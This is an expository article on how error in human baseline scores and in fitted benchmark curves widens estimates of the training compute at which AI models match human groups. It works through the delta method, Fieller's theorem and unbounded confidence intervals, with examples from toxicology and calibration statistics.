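# How uncertainty in human baselines widens estimates of the training compute at which AI reaches human scores

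## Reading a human-level compute figure off a benchmark curve

Researchers often estimate how much computation AI systems needed to match people on a test by plotting many models' scores against the computation used to train them, fitting a curve, and finding where it reaches the score of some human group. The training compute at that point is called the crossing compute. Both the curve and the human score come from imperfect measurements. Most of these curves rise slowly, so an error of a few percentage points in the human score can change the crossing compute by a factor of three, and in bad cases by a factor of ten or more.

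### Training compute and the logarithmic scale

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *artificial intelligence training computation* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). The totals are so large that writers give them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

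Developers often keep the figure to themselves, and outsiders then have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that maintains a database of AI models, describes two main ways to do so. One is to count operations. For a language model the usual approximation is

compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the examples are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The factor of six has a simple origin: producing an output takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The other way starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips by the training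 time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, Epoch AI reaches 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by this route.

Llama 3.1-405B thus took about 4,700 times as much compute as ImageGPT. On a linear axis long enough to show both, ImageGPT's compute would look like zero. A logarithmic axis avoids this by giving equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 10^23 to 10^24 is as wide as the step from 10^24 to 10^25. Each of these steps is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. A logarithmic axis is also useful because, over the middle range of many benchmarks, accuracy rises by a roughly constant number of points each time compute grows tenfold. Below, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so 10^25 FLOP corresponds to x = 25.

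### Benchmark curves, with their floors and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. When Epoch AI ran Meta's models on it, Llama 2-70B (trained with 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP) answered 25 percent correctly, Llama 3-70B (7.9 × 10^24 FLOP) 38 percent, and Llama 3.1-405B 51 percent. With enough results like these, one can fit a benchmark curve, a function that gives the expected accuracy at each level of training compute.

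The curve cannot be a straight line throughout, because accuracy has a lowest and a highest plausible value. Analysts therefore usually fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) cites earlier work that found this shape when plotting benchmark errors against the logarithm of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) concerns a different kind of compute, which developers spend on a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. There too a sigmoid gave more stable fits than the power law that is customary for the main stage. One common form is

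p(x) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here p(x) is the expected accuracy, c is the floor, d is the ceiling, m is the value of x halfway up the curve, and k sets how sharply the curve rises.

The floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 25 percent on a test with four options, but individual models can score below it. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 14 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs. Epoch AI explains elsewhere that such results come from strict scoring, which gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. These scores are poor measures of a model's knowledge of science, but they can lower the bottom end of a fitted curve.

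The ceiling is the highest score the fitted curve can reach. It may be below 100 percent, for example because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. On GPQA Diamond it cannot be much below, since Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. The three Llama models above score far lower than that. An analyst who fits a curve only to models of their strength has to assume a ceiling, because the data don't show where it is.

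### Where the human score meets the curve

The human baseline is the score assigned to a defined group of people on the benchmark. The group might be experts in the subject, or novices with no training in it, and the definition matters as much as the number. To find the crossing compute, one draws a horizontal line across the plot at the height of the human baseline, follows it to the curve, and drops straight down to the compute axis. In symbols, with h for the human score, the task is to find the x* that satisfies

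p(x*) = h

and the crossing compute is then 10^x* FLOP. For the sigmoid above, the solution is

x* = m + (1/k) × ln[(h − c) / (d − h)]

This expression is defined only when h lies above the floor and below the ceiling. If novices do no better than guessing, or experts score above the ceiling, the line and the curve never meet and there is no crossing compute to report.

People use the training compute at which a benchmark curve crosses a human group's score to estimate when AI systems matched that group. For example, a crossing at 10^25 FLOP would fall between Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B, both from 2024. People also compare the crossings for novices and experts to estimate how much compute separates the two groups. Each crossing describes the typical model among those used to fit the curve. It doesn't measure how much computation a human brain performs, and it changes over time because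 newer models tend to outscore older ones that used the same compute.

The weak point is the height of the horizontal line marking the human score. The baseline error is the difference between the reported human score and the score the defined group would get if measured without error. As an invented example, suppose a curve has a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 95 percent and a midpoint at 10^25 FLOP, near which it gains 10 accuracy points per order of magnitude of compute (Epoch AI gives a figure of about 12 for GPQA Diamond). A reported expert score of 60 percent puts the crossing at 10^25 FLOP. If the experts' true score is 65 percent, the extra 5 points take half an order of magnitude more compute. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.2, the correct crossing is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than triple the original estimate.

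### An old problem in statistics

Ordinary regression predicts an output from an input. Finding a crossing compute reverses the direction, and this reversed task is inverse prediction: estimating the input, here compute, that corresponds to a given output, here a score. Statisticians also call it calibration, after the practice of calibrating instruments. (The word has a separate meaning in forecasting, where it describes how well stated probabilities match outcomes.)

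NIST's *Single-Use Calibration Intervals*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, works through a small example. Pressure readings taken at known temperatures yield the fitted line

pressure = 7.749 + 3.930 × temperature

An engineer later observes a pressure of 178 and wants to estimate the temperature. Setting the fitted line equal to 178 and solving gives 43.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 41.1 to 45.6. The interval accounts for error in both the fitted line and the new reading. The benchmark problem is the same, with accuracy in place of pressure and log compute in place of temperature.

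Statisticians have long studied how to estimate an input from a fitted curve. Greenwell (2014), in *Topics in Statistical Calibration*, traces the standard estimator, which solves the fitted equation for the input, to Eisenhart (1939), in *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods and Their Use*. Toxicologists were already asking a similar question about poisons. J. W. Trevan introduced the LD50 test in 1927, according to *Determination of the Lethal Concentrations of Two Phenolic Acid Derivatives*. The LD50 is the dose that kills half of an exposed population. Pharmacologists use the related ED50 for the dose that produces half of a drug's full effect. Dose-response curves, like benchmark curves, are typically S-shaped, with a lower and an upper limit.

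Estimating the compute at which a benchmark curve reaches a human score is similar to estimating an effective dose from a dose-response curve. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* distinguishes relative effective doses, which refer to a position between the curve's own limits, from absolute ones, which refer to a fixed point on the probability scale. A crossing compute is absolute, because human performance sets the target score, which may not fall on the steep part of the curve. An ED50 is by definition in the middle, where the curve is steep, but doses for higher responses are much harder to estimate precisely. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* reports an ED50 of 0.064 micrograms per kilogram (95 percent interval 0.036 to 0.096) and an ED95, the dose for 95 percent of the full effect, of 0.242 (0.114 to 1.948). The upper end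 of the ED95 interval is 17 times the lower end, against less than three times for the ED50. The ED95 estimate is also well beyond the largest dose in the trial, 0.1 micrograms per kilogram. An analyst faces much the same problem when an expert score is near the top of a benchmark curve, above most of the models in the fit.

Greenwell distinguishes calibration in the narrow sense, which starts from an observed response, from regulation, which starts from a mean response that the user specifies. Epoch AI performs calibration in this narrow sense when it estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores, using sigmoids fitted to models of known compute. Estimating a crossing compute is more like regulation, because the aim is to find the compute at which models on average reach a target. But textbook regulation assumes the target is known exactly, while a human baseline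 comes from an experiment, often a small one. The baseline's error has to be added to the calculation separately because the fitted curve doesn't include it.

### What can go wrong, and two kinds of spread

Error in the crossing compute comes from four sources: the human score, the fitted curve, the scatter of individual models about that curve, and the compute estimates on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond show the scatter. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42 percent after about 10^24 FLOP of training, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33 percent after roughly twenty times as much. Models scatter partly because developers' methods improve over time and partly because, as *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* notes, each family of models converts compute into performance at its own rate.

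Epoch AI gives 90 percent confidence ranges for its compute estimates: within a factor of 3 for those it marks "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". It also warns that studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute should exclude models whose compute was inferred from those scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

Readers of any such estimate also need to distinguish a confidence interval from the spread of a population, which looks similar on a plot. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about one quantity, such as the average score of experts, while the spread expresses how much members of the population differ from one another. A 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. In calibration, this coverage is only approximate. When NIST simulated 10,000 data sets for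 one of its examples, 93.5 percent of the intervals captured the true value. *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* recounts that Trevan based the LD50 on the variation in susceptibility among individuals. Testing more animals narrows the confidence interval around the LD50 but does not reduce that variation.

The same holds for people who take a benchmark. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 experts average 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average is about 57 to 63 percent, while the middle 95 percent of individual experts score between about 30 and 90 percent. Lines drawn at 57 and 63 percent show the uncertainty in the compute at which models match the average expert, counting only the error from sampling people. Lines at 30 and 90 percent show the range of compute over which models go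 from passing weak experts to passing strong ones, and that range would be just as wide if the analyst knew every expert's score perfectly.

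## How the slope turns accuracy error into compute error

Suppose for now that an analyst knows the benchmark curve exactly. The error in the crossing compute then depends only on the error in the human score and the slope of the curve at that score. In practice, the fitted slope also has an error, which usually widens the intervals below.

### Dividing the error by the slope

The slope is the number of accuracy points a benchmark curve gains per order of magnitude of compute. In the earlier example, an error of 5 points at a slope of 10 came to half an order of magnitude. The general rule follows from the definition of the crossing, p(x*) = h. If the human score h changes by a small amount Δh, the crossing has to move by some amount Δx to bring the curve level with the new score. Over a short distance the curve is nearly straight, so

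Δh ≈ p′(x*) × Δx

where p′(x*) is the slope at the crossing. Dividing both sides by the slope gives Δx. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the error in an estimate, scales the same way:

SE(x*) = SE(h) / p′(x*)

This is the delta method, which finds the error of a calculated quantity by treating the calculation as locally linear. The result is exact for a straight line and a good approximation for a curve whose slope changes little over the width of the error.

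A standard formula for inverse prediction reduces to the same ratio. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, a paper on software for these problems, give the approximate standard error for a fitted straight line with slope b as

SE(x*) = (σ / |b|) × √(1/r + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / S)

Here σ is the scatter of single observations about the line, r is the number of repeat measurements of the new response, and n is the number of points in the fit. The average input of those points is x̄, and S is the sum of the inputs' squared distances from x̄. The terms with n and S come from error in the fitted line. Without them, the formula reduces to the standard error of the new measurement, σ/√r, divided by the slope.

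Statisticians call the ratio of a regression's error to its slope the standard error of inverse prediction. In their ratio, the error is the scatter of observations about the regression line, whereas here it is the error in the human score. The ratio is in units of the input, so it allows comparisons between measuring methods whose readings have different units, such as methods of estimating a person's radiation dose from a signal in their teeth (tooth dosimetry). It is equally useful for comparing benchmarks. If a human score has a standard error of 6 points and the curve has a slope of 12 points per order of magnitude of compute, the crossing has a standard error of half an order of magnitude. If the human score's standard error is only 3 points but the slope is also 3, the crossing's standard error is a full order of magnitude.

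Greenwell and Schubert Kabban show that treating a measured response as exact can make an interval much too narrow. In their example, researchers grew nasturtium at seven concentrations of an agrochemical and fitted a curve to the plants' weights. Three new samples from soil of one unknown concentration weighed 309, 296 and 419 milligrams, which gave an estimated concentration of 2.26 on the curve. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban then computed a 95 percent interval by bootstrap, a method that repeats the estimate many times on resampled data. With the average of the three weights held fixed, the interval ran from 2.04 to 2.52. When the three weights could vary too, it ran from 1.82 to 2.95, which is more than twice as wide. Error bars on a crossing compute are also too narrow if they reflect only the curve fit.

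### From log compute to a factor in compute

Because x* is a base-10 logarithm, adding an error of δ to it multiplies the compute by 10^δ:

10^(x* + δ) = 10^x* × 10^δ

It is therefore natural to state the error in compute as a factor. If the crossing is at 10^25 FLOP and x* has a standard error of 0.5, the range within one standard error is 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both ends are a factor of 3.2 from the center, although the upper end is about three times as far away in FLOP. The median summarizes the estimate better than the average, because a few very large values dominate the average. If the error in x* has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with this standard error, the average compute is 1.9 times the median.

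The table below gives the factor, 10^(error/slope), for a range of errors and slopes.

| Error in the human score | Slope 3 | Slope 6 | Slope 12 | Slope 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 points | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 points | 46 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 points | 2,200 | 46 | 6.8 | 3.9 |

*Factor by which the crossing compute is too high or too low. Slopes are in accuracy points per order of magnitude of compute.*

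An error of 3 points matters little for most purposes where the slope is 12 or 17, but it becomes a factor of ten in compute where the slope is 3. Doubling the error or halving the slope squares the factor. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so its factor is roughly the square of the factor for one standard error. For example, at a slope of 6, a standard error of 3 points gives a factor of 3.2, and the 95 percent interval extends a factor of 9.6 in each direction.

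If a study needs the standard error of the crossing to be at most a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, the standard error of the human score can be at most 0.30 times the slope. That is 3.6 points at a slope of 12 and 0.9 points at a slope of 3. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the invented example of 100 experts, averaging 18 people is precise enough at the steeper slope, but the shallower slope requires about 276.

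### How the slope changes along an S-shaped curve

On an S-shaped curve, the slope depends on the height of the human score, though the table treats it as a single number. The sigmoid introduced earlier has a floor c, ceiling d, midpoint m and steepness k, and psychometricians, who study test scores, call it the four-parameter logistic. Magis (2013), in *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*, credits it to Barton and Lord, who in 1981 extended an older model by letting the upper limit differ from one. The curve was originally used to give the chance that a person of a given ability answers one question correctly. petersenlab's *4-Parameter Logistic Curve*, a software manual page, labels the lower limit "guessing" and the upper limit "careless errors".

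To find the slope, let s be the fraction of the way the curve has climbed from floor to ceiling:

s = (p − c) / (d − c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Differentiating the right-hand side gives ds/dx = k × s × (1 − s). The accuracy p changes (d − c) times as fast as s, and 1 − s equals (d − p)/(d − c). Putting these together,

p′ = k × (p − c) × (d − p) / (d − c)

The slope is thus proportional to accuracy's distance from the floor multiplied by its distance from the ceiling. It is largest halfway between the two, where it equals k(d − c)/4, and it shrinks toward zero near either one because one of the distances approaches zero.

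The flattening comes from the mix of questions in the benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, assumes that accuracy rises roughly in line with a model's capability unless the test is much too hard or too easy for it. A somewhat better model still fails nearly every question on a test that is too hard, and has few questions left to gain on one that is too easy. In that framework, the curve's steepness depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability.

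In an example with invented inputs, the floor is 25 percent, the ceiling is 95 percent and the steepest slope, at 60 percent accuracy, is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. Solving k × 70/4 = 12 gives k = 0.686. The slope is then 7.7 points at 81 percent accuracy and 3.2 points at 90 percent. Under the local formula, a 3-point error in the human score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8 at 60 percent, 2.5 at 81 percent and nearly 9 at 90 percent.

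Published fits express steepness in different units, so some values need converting before they can be used as k. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* writes the same curve in terms of compute C, with (C_mid/C)^B in place of the exponential, where C_mid is the compute at the midpoint. The two forms agree when k = B × ln 10, or about 2.3 times B, so the exponent of 1.70 in that paper's longest run corresponds to k = 3.9. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses log10 compute, so its steepness parameter needs no conversion. Using B as k would make the calculated slope 2.3 times too small and the error, in orders of magnitude, 2.3 times too large.

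### Intervals near the ceiling

The local formula uses the slope at a single point, which works in the middle of the curve. Near the ceiling, though, the slope changes a great deal within the error bar. In the illustration, it falls from 4.9 points at 87 percent to 1.3 points at 93 percent. If the human score is 90 plus or minus 3, an analyst would do better to find the crossings for 87 and 93 with the exact solution for x* given earlier.

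The central crossing, at 90 percent, is 3.74 orders of magnitude above the midpoint of the curve. The crossings at 87 and 93 percent are 2.99 and 5.14 orders above the midpoint. The interval therefore extends 0.75 orders below the central crossing (a factor of 5.7) and 1.40 orders above it (a factor of 25). The local formula gives 0.94 orders on both sides.

| Human score (percent) | Slope at the central score | Local formula | Inverting both ends |
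|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 12.0 | ±0.25 | −0.25 to +0.25 |
| 81 ± 3 | 7.7 | ±0.39 | −0.36 to +0.43 |
| 90 ± 3 | 3.2 | ±0.94 | −0.75 to +1.40 |
| 92 ± 3 | 2.0 | ±1.52 | −1.08 to no upper limit |

*Illustration with invented inputs: error in the crossing, in orders of magnitude of compute, for a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 95 percent and a steepest slope of 12 points.*

The upper side is longer because the last few points below the ceiling take the most compute. Near the ceiling of this curve, each extra order of magnitude of compute roughly halves the remaining gap, so moving from 90 to 93 percent takes almost twice as many orders of magnitude as moving from 87 to 90.

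Inverting the ends of the interval works better because the curve always rises, so a higher score always corresponds to a higher crossing. The true human score therefore lies between 87 and 93 percent exactly when the true crossing lies between the crossings for those two scores. If the interval for the score has 95 percent coverage, so does the interval for the crossing, with no approximation. The local formula doesn't preserve coverage exactly, because its two limits correspond to human scores of 86.0 and 92.3 percent on the curve instead of 87 and 93 percent.

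Published examples show the same contrast between straight and curved relationships. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban fit a straight line to field-test readings of arsenic in 32 water samples, then estimate the true arsenic level behind a new reading of 3.0. The symmetric delta-method interval and the inversion interval agree to within 0.001. For the nasturtium data, where the fitted curve levels off, the delta method gives 1.69 to 2.84 and the full bootstrap gives 1.82 to 2.95. The bootstrap estimates have a long upper tail, and Greenwell and Schubert Kabban conclude that the symmetric interval may be unrealistic.

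RDocumentation's *investr*, the manual page for the same software, estimates the doses that kill given percentages of a sample of beetles by inverting interval ends. On a log scale, the interval for the 99 percent dose is 1.6 times as wide as the interval for the 50 percent dose, and it extends further above the estimate than below it. The parallel is only partial because the target percentages in that example are exact, so the width comes from uncertainty about the curve.

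### A straight line in place of the S-curve

An S-shaped curve is close to a straight line over the middle of its range, and some analysts fit a line because it is simpler. In the illustration, a line through the midpoint with a slope of 12 points stays within one point of the curve for scores from 45 to 75 percent. An analyst who had only models scoring in that range could hardly tell which shape is right.

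The line and the curve reach a human score of 70 percent at nearly the same compute, 0.83 and 0.86 orders of magnitude above the midpoint, respectively. At 81 percent, the line gives 1.75 orders and the curve 2.02, a difference of a factor of 1.9 in compute. At 90 percent, the line gives 2.50 and the curve 3.74, a factor of 17.

The line and the curve also give different error bars. For a score of 90 plus or minus 3, the line, whose slope is 12 everywhere, gives an interval from 2.25 to 2.75 orders of magnitude above the midpoint, while the curve gives 2.99 to 5.14. These intervals do not overlap, so an analyst who reports only one leaves out the uncertainty about whether the line or the curve is right, which is larger than the uncertainty from the human score. If the curve is right, the line underestimates the compute needed for expert-level performance, and its interval is too narrow.

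In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a line and a sigmoid to the scores from two runs of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, with compute measured in hours of chip time. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over the range of the data. The researchers then continued both runs to almost twice the compute. The scores of a model trained only on mathematics followed the line more closely, while those of a model trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the line increasingly overpredicted them. These were single runs rather than a collection of different models, and a factor of two in compute is only 0.3 orders of magnitude. Even so, the results suggest that a good fit in the middle of a curve is weak evidence about where the curve meets a high human score.

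### When there is no crossing

A crossing exists only for human scores between the floor and the ceiling. In the illustration, the ceiling is 95 percent, and the compute at the crossing grows without limit as the human score approaches it.

One end of a score interval can lack a crossing even when the center has one. For a score of 92 plus or minus 3, the crossing for the lower end is 3.45 orders of magnitude above the midpoint, but the upper end is at the ceiling and has no crossing. The interval therefore supports only a lower bound on the crossing compute. For a novice group that scores 28 plus or minus 3 on this benchmark, the compute interval has an upper limit, 3.45 orders of magnitude below the midpoint, but no lower limit. The local formula hides this problem because it returns a finite range whenever the central score has a crossing.

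The result also depends on whether "plus or minus 3" means one standard error or a 95 percent interval. If 3 points is the standard error of a human score of 90 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 84 to 96 percent, which includes the ceiling. The interval for the crossing then starts 1.3 orders of magnitude below the central value and has no upper limit. If analysts simulate the error by drawing many possible human scores, about 5 percent of the draws will have no crossing. Dropping those draws would bias the result downward, because they are the highest scores. Counting their crossings as infinitely large keeps the median and the lower limit correct, although the average no longer exists.

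If a fitted curve never reaches the human score, models on that curve may never match the group, or the analyst may only have set the ceiling too low. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows how much can depend on the fit. For a training run that leveled off near 65 percent, a sigmoid fitted to roughly the first half of the run put the ceiling at 64.5 percent, while a power law fitted to the same data put it at 100 percent. Only the power law would have reached a target score of 80 percent. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74 percent, so it would no longer have reached that target either.

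Estimating a ceiling requires models that have nearly reached it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimated ceilings between 12 and 47 percent for ten training runs of 20-million-parameter models. It did not estimate ceilings for larger models, because their scores were still rising when the runs ended. Finding those ceilings would have required roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

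## Confidence intervals when the curve is estimated too

The calculations above treated the benchmark curve as known. But analysts fit it to a limited number of models, so its height and slope also have errors, which add to the error from the human score. The error in the slope matters most because the crossing formula divides by the slope. If the true slope could be close to zero, the crossing could be at almost any level of compute. A straight line is enough to show this and keeps the algebra simple.

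### The delta method with three sources of error

Let the fitted line be

accuracy = a + b × x

where a is the intercept and b is the slope. Setting accuracy equal to the human score h and solving for x gives the crossing:

x* = (h − a) / b

The human score, the intercept and the slope are all estimates. To see how their errors affect the crossing, write the same equation as h = a + b × x* and change every quantity by a small amount. Ignoring the product of two small changes,

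Δh = Δa + x* × Δb + b × Δx*

so the change in the crossing is

Δx* = (Δh − Δa − x* × Δb) / b

For a fixed set of questions, the error in the human score is independent of the errors in the fitted line, because people produced one and models the other. The variance of the crossing (the square of its standard error) is then

Var(x*) ≈ [Var(h) + Var(a) + x*² × Var(b) + 2 × x* × Cov(a, b)] / b²

Here Cov(a, b), the covariance, measures how far errors in the intercept and the slope go together. In an ordinary least-squares fit it disappears if the analyst counts x from the average log compute of the fitted models. The intercept a is then the models' mean accuracy, and x* is the number of orders of magnitude between their mean compute and the crossing. All values of x below are on this scale, and the formula shortens to

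Var(x*) ≈ [Var(h) + Var(a) + x*² × Var(b)] / b²

With only the human-score term, this is the known-curve formula from before. An error in mean accuracy acts in the same way, since raising the whole line by a point has the same effect as lowering the human score by a point. The slope term is different because it grows with the square of the distance from mean compute. A fitted line pivots around its central point, so an error in the slope hardly matters near the center and matters a great deal far from it. (The formula also takes each model's compute as exact, although errors there tend to flatten the fitted slope.)

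Suppose, using invented numbers, that the slope is 12 points per order of magnitude of compute, with a standard error of 3, and that mean accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. The human score is 20 points above mean accuracy, with a standard error of 3.3. The estimated crossing is then 20/12 = 1.67 orders of magnitude above mean compute, or about 46 times as much. Inside the brackets, the human score contributes 10.9, mean accuracy 4 and the slope 25, for a total of 39.9. Its square root is 6.3 points, and dividing by 12 gives a standard error of 0.53 orders of magnitude. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.64 to 2.70 orders of magnitude above mean compute, or about 4 to 500 times as much.

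In this example, the slope accounts for 63 percent of the variance and the human score for 27 percent. An analyst who treated the curve as known would report a standard error of 0.28, about half the correct figure.

### Fieller's theorem

The delta interval is symmetric, but errors in the slope affect the crossing asymmetrically. If the true slope in the illustration is 6 instead of 12, the crossing rises from 1.67 to 3.33, but if it is 18, the crossing falls only to 1.11. The statistician E. C. Fieller dealt with this in papers between 1932 and 1954, using a method that never divides by the estimated slope. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide to confidence limits for ratios, gives a derivation that applies directly to the crossing.

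Pick any candidate value x and ask whether it could be the true crossing. If it is, the true line passes through the true human score at x, so the true value of h − a − b × x is zero. The estimated value will differ from zero because of measurement error. It is a sum of quantities with roughly normal errors, so its own error is roughly normal too, with variance

Var(h) + Var(a) + x² × Var(b)

A standard 95 percent test keeps the candidate if the estimated difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. After squaring both sides, the condition is

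(h − a − b × x)² ≤ 1.96² × [Var(h) + Var(a) + x² × Var(b)]

The confidence set consists of every x that passes the test. The true crossing passes 95 percent of the time, wherever it is, so the set has 95 percent coverage.

To find the set, write G for the gap h − a and V for Var(h) + Var(a), and collect the powers of x:

[b² − 1.96² × Var(b)] × x² − 2 × b × G × x + [G² − 1.96² × V] ≤ 0

With the numbers from the illustration this becomes

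109.4 × x² − 480 × x + 342.8 ≤ 0

which holds for x between 0.90 and 3.49, or from 8 to about 3,100 times mean compute. Both limits are higher than those of the delta method, and the upper one is six times as high in compute.

Testing individual candidates shows why the two intervals differ. At x = 0.64, the lower delta limit, the line is 12.3 points below the human score. This candidate is close to mean compute, so slope error adds little, and the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points. The gap is 2.9 standard errors, so Fieller's test rejects the candidate. At x = 3, the line is 16 points above the human score, but slope error is large and the standard error is 9.8 points. The gap is 1.6 standard errors, so Fieller's test keeps this candidate, which the delta interval excludes. The delta method is wrong in both cases because it uses the standard error at the estimated crossing for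 every candidate.

The delta interval may still have about the right coverage overall. In simulations, Franz found 95 percent delta limits accurate when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value, and here it is a quarter. But when the interval misses, the true crossing is usually above it, because an overestimated slope makes the estimated crossing too low and the interval too narrow.

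The multiplier 1.96 is suitable when the standard errors are well known. With few models, a larger value from Student's t distribution is better. For 12 models this value is 2.23, which widens the Fieller interval in the illustration to between 0.82 and 4.02. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban describe the t-based interval as exact for a straight line when the new measurements have the same scatter as the fitted data. A human score comes from a separate experiment with its own error, so the interval for the crossing compute is only approximate.

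The method also works for linear fits with more than one predictor. *Interval Estimation in Calibration Models* (Fox, 1991) demonstrates this with data on gasoline yields. Fox fitted a model with four predictors to 31 observations, then used the yield of a 32nd to infer one of its predictors, a vaporization temperature. The estimate was 174, with a 95 percent interval from 133 to 212, and the true value was 190. An analyst could use the same approach for a benchmark fit that includes both release date and compute.

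### When the interval has no upper limit

The Fieller set is an ordinary interval only if the coefficient of x² is positive, which requires

|b| / SE(b) > 1.96

The slope must differ significantly from zero at the chosen confidence level. The slope in the illustration is four standard errors from zero, so it easily meets this condition.

Now suppose its standard error is 6.5 instead of 3. The ratio is 1.85, the coefficient of x² turns negative, and the set becomes every x above 0.70 or below −26.9. The values below −26.9 correspond to lines that slope downward. If mean compute is 10^25 FLOP, these values refer to training runs of less than one operation, so an analyst can ignore them. That leaves a lower limit of about 5 times mean compute and no upper limit. For the same inputs, the delta method gives −0.21 to 3.55, which looks like an ordinary but wide interval.

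In some cases the set excludes nothing at all. This happens when

b² / Var(b) + G² / V < 1.96²

If the slope's standard error is 6.5 and the human score is only 2 points above mean accuracy, the left side is 3.68 and the right side is 3.84, so every level of compute is consistent with the data. The line might be flat at exactly the human score, and it would then match that score at every level of compute.

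von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture that covers all these cases. Plot the slope on the horizontal axis and the gap G on the vertical axis, and mark the estimate as a point with an ellipse around it for the error. The crossing is the gap divided by the slope, so it equals the steepness of a line from the origin to the point. The confidence set consists of the steepnesses of all lines from the origin that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, they form a bounded interval. If it overlaps the axis, some of the lines are vertical or nearly so, and the set has no upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line touches it.

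A denominator that barely passes the test can produce very wide intervals. Franz reanalyzed four ratios from an earlier study. For one of them, the Fieller upper limit was 498, while every other method gave an upper limit below 10. With slightly more noise in the denominator, the Fieller interval would have had no upper limit.

### The Gleser–Hwang theorem

Any valid method, including Fieller's, will sometimes give an interval with no upper limit. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models* that, for a class of problems that includes inverse prediction, no confidence interval has both a positive guaranteed coverage and a finite average length. Guaranteed coverage means the lowest coverage over all the true values that the statistical model allows.

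A nearly flat line shows why. Suppose the true slope is 0.001 points per order of magnitude. If the true human score is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 points above mean accuracy, the crossing is at x = 1, 10 or 100, respectively. Measurement errors of several points make these cases indistinguishable, so a method with 95 percent coverage must include each of the three values in about 95 percent of data sets. With still smaller slopes, the argument extends to any value, however large. When the slope is practically zero, a valid method must therefore return an unbounded set about 95 percent of the time.

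Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a wider class of models. He showed that in such problems any interval of the form "estimate plus or minus a constant times the standard error" has a worst-case coverage of zero, whatever its nominal level. Correcting the standard errors does not help, and neither does the bootstrap if it always returns finite limits. Because this result concerns the worst case, it does not contradict Franz's finding that the delta method works well for steep, precisely measured slopes. But an analyst needs some reason to believe that the true slope is steep before relying on that finding.

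Dufour also showed that a valid method must sometimes return an unbounded set even when the true slope is far from zero. In the illustration, if the true slope is 12 and its standard error is 3, the Fieller interval would be unbounded in about 2 percent of repeated studies. With a standard error of 6.5, it would be unbounded in about 55 percent.

If researchers report a crossing only when its interval is finite, coverage among the reported intervals can be much lower than 95 percent. Franz points out that the 95 percent coverage applies to all the sets together, and that the unbounded ones contribute to it. Tsao (1998), in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, showed that under some conditions the minimum coverage among the finite sets is zero, and used the result to confirm a conjecture by Jerzy Neyman about Fieller's sets.

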